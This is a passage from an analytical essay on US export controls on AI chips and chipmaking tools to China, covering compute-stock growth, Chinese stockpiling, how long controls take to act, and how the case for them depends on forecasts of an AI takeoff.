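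Growth has recently been a little slower than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6 times in a year. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. With 2.6-fold growth, 62 percent of the leader's stock is less than a year old, and the ratio rises from 7 to 18 and then to 47.

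The table adds less extreme cases, in which the leader starts with 14 million H100e and the rival with 2 million, close to the ratio in Epoch AI's import count.

| Leader's yearly growth | What the rival adds | Ratio at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Nothing | 7 | 21 | 63 |
| 2.6 times | Nothing | 7 | 18 | 47 |
| 2.6 times | 0.88 million H100e a year | 7 | 13 | 25 |
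| 2.6 times | Half of what it needs to keep pace | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 2.6 times | All of what it needs to keep pace | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 0.88 million. To keep pace, the rival would have to add 3.2 million in the first year and 8.3 million in the second.

A control that permanently halves the rival's additions would eventually double the ratio, from 7 to 14. It would achieve 44 percent of that increase in the first year and 74 percent within two. If the leader's stock grew by only 20 percent a year, the control would achieve 18 percent of the increase within two years, because old chips would still make up most of both stocks. The AI industry's rapid growth therefore makes chip controls work unusually quickly, at least on the compute stock.

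The effect on the time lead is smaller than these ratios suggest. At the 15-fold growth in effective compute used earlier, a complete cutoff adds about four months to the lead in its first year. Halving the rival's additions to its compute lengthens the lead by about three months in the long run.

### How chips age

Chips fail, become expensive to run compared with newer ones, and become less suited to new kinds of work. Only failure reduces the compute a rival has.

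Epoch AI estimates that chips last three to six years, which implies that about 15 to 28 percent stop working each year if they fail at a constant rate. If both sides lost chips at that rate, the rival in the table that adds nothing would face a ratio between 60 and 80 after two years instead of 47. The ratio is higher because the leader loses a smaller share of its chips, most of which are new. These loss rates may be too high for a rival under export controls, since owners who can buy better chips often retire old ones that still work.

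An aging chip becomes more expensive to run only relative to newer chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power consumption of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled about every 15 years, far more slowly than their speed. Work per watt therefore doubles about every 1.6 years, so a new chip does roughly nine times as much work per unit of electricity as a five-year-old one. An American company with a full data center and no spare power has a good reason to replace its older chips.

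A rival that has plenty of power but can't buy better chips has little reason to retire its old ones. Epoch AI lists the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, at $12,000 and 400 watts. If servers and cooling bring the total to 800 watts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power to run one for a year costs about $560. That is less than 5 percent of the chip's original price, so a company short of compute would probably run it until it broke. Shortages also keep old chips in use in the United States. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 percent that year.

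New kinds of work can make a chip obsolete faster. Epoch AI has an index of how many agent tasks a chip can handle at once, when each agent has 262,000 tokens of stored context and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. By this index, one Nvidia GB300 can do as much as eight H200s, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the figures. The world's capacity for such work recently grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. If a leader with seven times a rival's capacity grew at that rate while the rival added nothing, it would have 32 times the rival's capacity after a year.

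That probably overstates how quickly old chips lose their value. The index leaves out software quality, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects the next gain, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip, to be about 2.2 times instead of eight.

Older chips also lack some of the number formats that new models use. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's chips gained built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic only in 2024. An older chip can usually convert a 4-bit model into a format it supports, but it loses the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic. A rival can also give each chip the work it does best. Patel and colleagues imagined Chinese developers pre-training models on H800s bought in 2023, doing later training on H20s, and serving users on H20s and Huawei's chips.

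### What China stockpiled

Huawei's largest known stockpile of processors came from TSMC. RAND reports that Huawei used a Chinese front company to obtain about 3 million dies, in breach of American controls. It estimates that the dies provided as much computing power as about 1 million H100s. That is about 50% more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025. The wafers cost Huawei roughly $500 million, according to Epoch AI.

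These TSMC dies kept Huawei's production going while SMIC was learning to make its own. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's shipments rose from 507,000 AI chips in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025, and would have been much lower without the dies. In September 2025 they expected the supply to run out within nine months.

Chinese companies also bought foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States could stop them. RAND says that the chip industry leaked the coming restrictions in July 2024, five months before BIS announced them. BIS then gave companies from 2 to 31 December to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month, and China accumulated 13 million in total, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

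Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the memory went to Huawei. After subtracting what Huawei used in 2024 and 2025, it estimates that Huawei started 2026 with enough memory for about 280,000 more 910Cs, and it models Huawei as using up that memory during the year. On this estimate, stockpiling delayed the full effect of the memory control by about two years.

There is less evidence that Chinese companies rushed to buy finished chips before the rules of October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 32,000 H800s in the second quarter of that year, 57,000 in the third and 20,000 in the fourth. The third-quarter rise could reflect stockpiling, but sales of the unrestricted H100 rose almost as much (72 percent, compared with 76 percent for the H800), so Nvidia may have been able to make more of both.

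Chinese chipmakers stockpiled tools too. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT bought several years' worth in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, which did not happen. They write that Japan and the Netherlands have often matched new American restrictions only after six months, or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies place rush orders with Japanese and Dutch suppliers. When Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025, restricted tools could also reach China through a third country, because neither Japan nor the Netherlands had matching rules on re-exports.

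Stockpiled chipmaking tools are worth more in the long run than stockpiled chips. Chips equal to 1 million H100s, if all had been running, would have made up about 15 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2024 and 5 percent a year later. Their share would be about 2 percent at the end of 2026 if the world's stock grows 2.6-fold that year. A lithography machine bought in 2024 can still make chips in 2030, using Huawei's 2030 design. Stocks of dies and memory are more like stocks of chips, because Huawei can use each piece only once.

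Chipmaking tools need spare parts and maintenance, and a factory has to replace every critical machine that fails. The tools also limit how fine a pattern the factory can print, no matter how many it has. SMIC's stockpile of tools may therefore help it make more chips without helping it make chips as advanced as TSMC's.

### How long the delay should be

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied Chinese chipmaking, estimated in 2025 that a developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model with them.

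| What the control restricts | First effect | Effect on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Within about a year, on installed compute | After one to two years |
| Memory and chip-design software | Probably between the other two | Probably between the other two |
| Chipmaking tools, if restricted in 2025 | Late 2020s, on chip output | One to two years after that, around 2030 |

The two steps for finished chips take 12 to 30 months in total, so the delay could be somewhat longer than the one to two years in his summary. It could also be shorter. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks. Controls affect inference sooner than they affect new models, because a developer can run a finished model as soon as the chips are working.

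Grunewald based his estimate for tools partly on the 2019 ban on EUV exports. He thought it was clear by 2023, about four years later, that the ban was holding SMIC back. He also said that new controls could substantially reduce China's compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

### What has happened since October 2022

The estimates for chip controls fit events reasonably well if one allows for a flaw in the first rules. According to RAND, errors in the 2022 specifications let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800. By Epoch AI's measure, these matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100. Epoch AI estimates that about 238,000 of them had been sold by the end of 2023. The controls on the best chips therefore effectively began in October 2023, when BIS extended them to both models.

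The controls should have begun to affect Chinese models 12 to 30 months after October 2023, between October 2024 and April 2026. DeepSeek released R1 early in that period, in January 2025, and had bought its H800s before the rule changed. R1 mainly showed what a developer could do with chips it already had, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

Signs of a shortage came later. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was serving R1 slowly to save compute and that a lack of chips was delaying its work on models that handle images as well as text. They claimed that without the controls DeepSeek would already have released its V4 model. V4 came out in April 2026, so if they were right, the controls delayed it by at least seven months. But they favor strict controls, and it is hard to check what would have happened without them.

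In January 2026, Alibaba's Lin described a severe compute shortage. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day trip to several leading Chinese AI companies, also concluded that compute shortages were holding them back. These accounts show that Chinese developers need more chips, but they don't show how much of the shortage comes from the export controls.

The record of the best models is less clear. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, and most measurements in 2026 were no higher. If the controls had sharply reduced what Chinese developers could build, the lag would probably have grown by now. Smuggling, rental, legal H20 sales and copying may all have kept it from growing. Another possible explanation, based on Heim's argument, is that a shortage would affect customers and smaller developers before it affected a country's best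 model.

The memory controls of December 2024 produced a visible change sooner than the tool controls did. By the start of 2026, Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR chip, which uses slower memory because Chinese HBM was scarce. However, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026, whereas Patel and colleagues had expected it to fall. Output grew because Huawei had more foreign memory than they had assumed and was willing to sell chips without HBM.

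It is still too early to judge Grunewald's forecast for tool controls. SMIC has kept expanding its advanced production despite the 2022 restrictions, which could mean either that the controls take a long time to have an effect or that they are too weak to matter.

Rental controls have had the quickest reported effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases because tighter rental restrictions reduced its access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asian data centers. A company that rents its chips has no stockpile, so the restrictions could plausibly affect it within weeks. But data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a license, and Zhipu may have had other reasons for delaying its releases.

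### What the delay means for judging controls

An early evaluation will usually show that a control has done little. A year after a chip control, the rival still has nearly all its old chips, and many of its new models were trained on compute it bought before the control. A government that expected immediate results might drop the policy just as it was beginning to work.

The delay can also become an excuse for a policy that doesn't work. Supporters can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect and when, and Epoch AI's account of memory gives them a prediction to test. If Huawei has used up its foreign HBM by the end of 2026, its production of chips with HBM in 2027 should depend almost entirely on Chinese and smuggled supply. If production rises far beyond what those sources were expected to support, then the stockpile was bigger than Epoch AI thinks, or smuggling or Chinese production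 grew faster than expected. A shortfall in production would be much better evidence that the control works than anything observable in 2025.

Loosening a control has a delayed effect too. Grunewald's estimate implies that if Nvidia had begun large deliveries of H200s when Trump allowed the sales in December 2025, the first effects on Chinese models would have appeared between December 2026 and the end of 2027. Officials could easily have concluded by mid-2026 that the sales were harmless.

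The effect of one year's chip sales also lasts, but it shrinks over time. Suppose the rival in the earlier example adds 0.88 million H100e a year from Huawei and, in the first year only, receives the same amount in H200s. If none of the chips fail, it has 31 percent more compute at the end of the first year than it would have had without the sale, and 19 percent more at the end of the third. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the first advantage is equivalent to a little over one month of growth and the second to a little under one month. Repeated sales would have a larger effect.

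Selling a rival chipmaking tools gives it less compute at first than selling it chips, but can give it more over time. Suppose a government could sell either chips totaling 1 million H100e or tools that can make 300,000 H100e a year. After one year, the chips would have provided over three times as much compute as the tools. In the fourth year, the tools' total output would overtake the chips, and the tools could keep producing. If the government later changed its mind, it could refuse to service the tools, but it could not get back the chips they had already made.

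## Whether controls matter most in a short window around takeoff

The delay before a control takes effect matters much more if there is a deadline. Many supporters of strict controls believe there is one. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A takeoff will begin within a few years.
2. During the takeoff, each side's progress will depend mainly on its compute.
3. China cannot make enough chips of its own before then.
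4. Controls do most of their harm to American interests later, when it will matter less.

Supporters can use the fourth step to answer critics who say controls backfire. A supporter can accept that controls will give China a stronger chip industry by 2035 and still favor the controls if a takeoff settles the contest by 2028.

### Where the argument came from

This reasoning was already influential in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule. The political scientist Henry Farrell described the rule at the time as a set of five bets: that more compute would keep producing better AI, that artificial general intelligence was close, that export controls work, that BIS had the staff and information to run a worldwide licensing system, and that the next administration would keep the rule. The next administration dropped it within four months.

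In Farrell's account, a short lead seemed so valuable because of the belief that AGI was close. The first country to build AGI could use it to build better systems. An unnamed official told the Financial Times that the United States was in "a critical window", with models 6 to 18 months ahead of China's. Farrell doubted that AGI was near, but he granted that if it was, Washington could get some things wrong as long as it stayed ahead for long enough.

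The AI Futures Project placed the window in 2027 and 2028, and Anthropic's 2028 scenarios assume similar timing. The project's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much controls added to the American lead in 2025. It estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and that controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for the Chinese companies. On those estimates, American companies would have added 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies, compared with 4 times as much without controls. At the 15-fold growth rate used earlier, the difference amounts to about two months of lead. The effect would be larger if McGuire is right that Chinese companies spend little because they can't get the chips.

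The project considers better enforcement very cheap for what it might achieve, citing a CNAS recommendation to spend $57 million on enforcement, including $12 million for a chip registry and random inspections.

One can support export controls without believing that they matter most in a short window around takeoff. BIS referred to "super intelligence" chips when it announced its remote-access rule in November 2026, but the reason it gave for the rule was that companies were getting around existing restrictions.

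### Manheim's objection and Grunewald's reply

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, objected in 2025 that new controls would make little difference whether takeoff was near or far. If it came before 2028, he wrote, it was already too late to change where the chips would be, because policies on factories and power plants take years to have an effect. If AI instead added a few percentage points to yearly growth, models would spread everywhere long before any country gained a decisive advantage. The countries that used AI best would then benefit most, whoever made the chips.

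Manheim also compared a ban on chip exports to a tax, since buyers who want the chips badly enough will pay smugglers. He added that chips a quarter as efficient could still compete at inference in a country where power cost less than a quarter as much. That calculation leaves out the price of the chips, which is much larger than the cost of running them.

A commenter who works on chip export policy replied that takeoff could come at any time between 2025 and 2035, and that China was unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035. He also thought controls could work without stopping every chip. Russia still sells its oil despite sanctions, but for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price.

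Grunewald's reply was a stronger objection to Manheim's argument. Manheim had reasoned mostly from the time it takes to build factories, which has little bearing on a ban on finished chips. Grunewald estimated that chip controls adopted in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027, and tool controls by around 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project then expected superhuman coders in 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected them in the early 2030s. Chip controls could therefore matter even to people who thought takeoff was near.

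Grunewald also disputed Manheim's assumption that Chinese companies could use rented chips, or American models, about as well as their own. Grunewald argued that large developers want control over their clusters, that a government can seize chips on its own territory, and that the US government could cut Chinese customers off from most of the world's rentable compute. The remote-access rule, which begins to cut them off, took effect three days after BIS filed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

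Manheim came to accept Grunewald's timing, agreed that rented chips were a poorer substitute than he had thought, and concluded that chip export controls probably would matter. He also came to think that where chips are made matters somewhat, because a buyer can't verify that a finished chip has no backdoor. But he was still not convinced that policies to move chip production would matter much, and he pointed out that tool controls that start working in 2030 are no use to someone who expects takeoff by then. His objection therefore still applies to factories and new tool controls, but not to finished chips.

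### How the answer depends on the date

The table compares three policies a government might adopt at the end of 2026. "Chip controls" restrict China's purchase, smuggling and rental of chips but let it buy chipmaking tools, while "tool controls" restrict tool purchases but not access to chips. The entries are rough judgments based on the earlier delays and production estimates, and they assume that compute matters a great deal in a takeoff.

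| Takeoff | No controls | Chip controls only | Tool controls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | China buys as many leading chips as it can afford and suppliers can deliver. The American lead shrinks but probably survives, because American budgets are larger. | Large effect. China has its existing chips and Huawei's small output. If takeoff comes early in 2027, most of the effect comes from ending rentals. | Almost no effect. Tools delivered in 2027 would make few chips in time. |
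| Around 2030 | China has several years of purchases and the first output from factories with better foreign tools. | Largest effect. China misses several years of purchases, and its own output is still far below Nvidia's. | Moderate effect. China makes fewer chips but can import more. |
| After 2035 | China buys chips and runs modern factories. The gap depends on money, power and skill. | Small or even harmful effect. China makes its own chips with foreign tools, in a protected home market. | Possibly the largest effect, if China still lacks good EUV machines. Small if it has them. |

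At the 2.6-fold yearly growth used earlier, chips added in the last two years make up 85 percent of a country's stock if none fail. The two years before takeoff therefore matter far more than the five years before them. Chip controls probably do more around 2030 than in 2027 because, as CSIS argues, pooling chips will no longer be enough by 2030.

New tool controls have little effect in the first case, but earlier ones still matter. Without the 2019 ban on EUV exports, Huawei would probably be producing far more computing power today. A government that wants tool controls to affect a takeoff has to adopt them many years in advance.

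Chips sold in 2027 hardly matter for a takeoff after 2035, since most of them will have failed by then. A government could sell chips for years and stop about two years before takeoff, but only if it could predict the takeoff that far ahead and China still needed foreign chips at that point. Controls on chipmaking tools make that continued need more likely.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* is more pessimistic, and expects controls to backfire if major advances take a decade or more. This objection applies more to chip controls than to tool controls, which make independence harder. Controls have also cost toolmakers less than they feared. They first warned of a "death spiral", but the center cites industry research that found the first two years of controls were very good for their business.

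Grunewald and Manheim disagreed about the 2030s too. Manheim expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production after 2035. Grunewald cited an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

### When forecasters expect takeoff

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, his colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of one existing by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project.

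In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

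Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's forecast. The forecasters could not confidently explain why their model had been wrong. This unexplained error is a good reason to abandon the old forecast, but it also makes the new one less reliable. Their simpler extrapolations, several of which don't use the model, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

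The idea has spread beyond specialists. In *I was seriously wrong*, published on the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) writes that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines have shortened but worries that some people are overreacting. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was February 2033 in early September, according to a reader's comment on a post by the AI Futures Project. That date predates METR's estimate and may have changed since.

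| Forecast | Made in 2026 | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Halstead | August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus | September | AGI | Median February 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
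| thezvi | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. An automated coder would probably come before a takeoff, while AGI might arrive during one.

If the November forecast is right, even new chip controls may come too late to affect the models that start the takeoff. By Grunewald's estimates, a chip control adopted in December 2026 would first affect new models between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The control would reduce inference sooner, which would limit how many AI researchers China could run. Rental restrictions could have an effect within months. If Metaculus's date is right, takeoff falls between the second and third rows of the first table, and tool controls become much more important.

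A takeoff in 2027 would also raise doubts about the second step of the argument. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. After such a theft, the leader would be ahead mainly in chips.

Forecasts that can move by three years in three months are a poor basis for choosing a single date. thezvi says a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. For export controls, this favors restricting both chips and tools, because each restriction helps at dates when the other does little.

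### Whether a visible window could provoke a crisis

A government that expects to be much weaker in two years has a reason to act now. If Washington says openly that its lead will become permanent around 2028, Beijing may decide to disrupt American AI before then, through sabotage, theft or the move against Taiwan that the Cairo Review essay warned of. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that controls could make war less damaging to China. As Chinese companies learn to do without Taiwan's chips, Chinese leaders might conclude that a conflict would hurt the United States more than China.

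China is unlikely to stop depending on Taiwan for chips within the next few years, when fear of an early American takeoff would be strongest. Epoch AI's estimate of each country's exposure to chip disruptions suggests that China still has more to lose than the United States. The center's argument is more serious for a takeoff in the 2030s.

A war would also be an unreliable way to stop an early takeoff. If American companies' compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year, losing that year's deliveries would leave them with 38 percent of what they expected. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would set them back about four months. China would lose most of its foreign chips too. But frightened leaders may not reason this way, and stealing a model or sabotaging a data center would cost far less than a war.

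So far Beijing has not behaved as if it had only two years. It kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed, giving up compute now for a stronger chip industry later. In August the AI Futures Project saw no sign of the merger of Chinese AI projects that its scenario had placed in mid-2026. In his CSIS paper, Harithas expects China to hide its breakthroughs to avoid a clash while it is still weak. That would make a deliberate early attack less likely, but secrecy also makes it easier for each side to misjudge the other.

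### Whether controls get in the way of agreements on safety

Controls are most valuable to Washington just before a takeoff, when an agreement with Beijing would also be most valuable. If Beijing demands access to chips in return for an agreement, a government that believes controls matter most in this window will be least willing to grant it then. Manheim thinks that in the fastest takeoffs, the most important protection is global cooperation to keep AI under human control, and that fights over hardware make such cooperation harder.

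Anthropic, by contrast, expects a larger lead to give Washington more leverage. The AI Futures Project would accept either diplomacy or competition if Washington pursued it seriously. It says an administration that wants good relations with China should use them to negotiate a treaty on AI development, and one that wants to compete should enforce its export controls properly. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

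There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. But smuggling makes it harder to agree on a limit on training, because each side would need to know roughly where the other's chips are. This is a better argument for tracking chips than for refusing to sell them.

### Whether anyone would use the lead

A lead of a few months helps only if someone uses it. Defenders, for example, could use the time to fix their systems before others can attack them. In early December 2026, the US government and companies including Apple, Google and OpenAI urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. In *AI #197*, thezvi warned that AI will gain other unexpected capabilities, and that some could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

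American developers could also use their lead to slow down. Leading developers paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, and Amodei has published a second essay on pacing AI development, which includes proposals for legislation. If Chinese models are seven months behind, American developers could in principle stop for about seven months before losing their lead. By the earlier estimate, closing the smuggling and rental channels would add about three months. The pause might be able to last even longer, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy.

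No company can use all of this time by itself. OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 amounted to less than two months, so a company that paused for longer would probably fall behind an American competitor well before a Chinese one caught up. To use all of it, American developers would need an agreement among themselves or a law that applied to all of them.

A long pause would also delay takeoff. A delay from 2027 to 2030 would give chip controls time to have their full effect and new tool controls time to start working, but a much longer delay would give China time to build its own supply.
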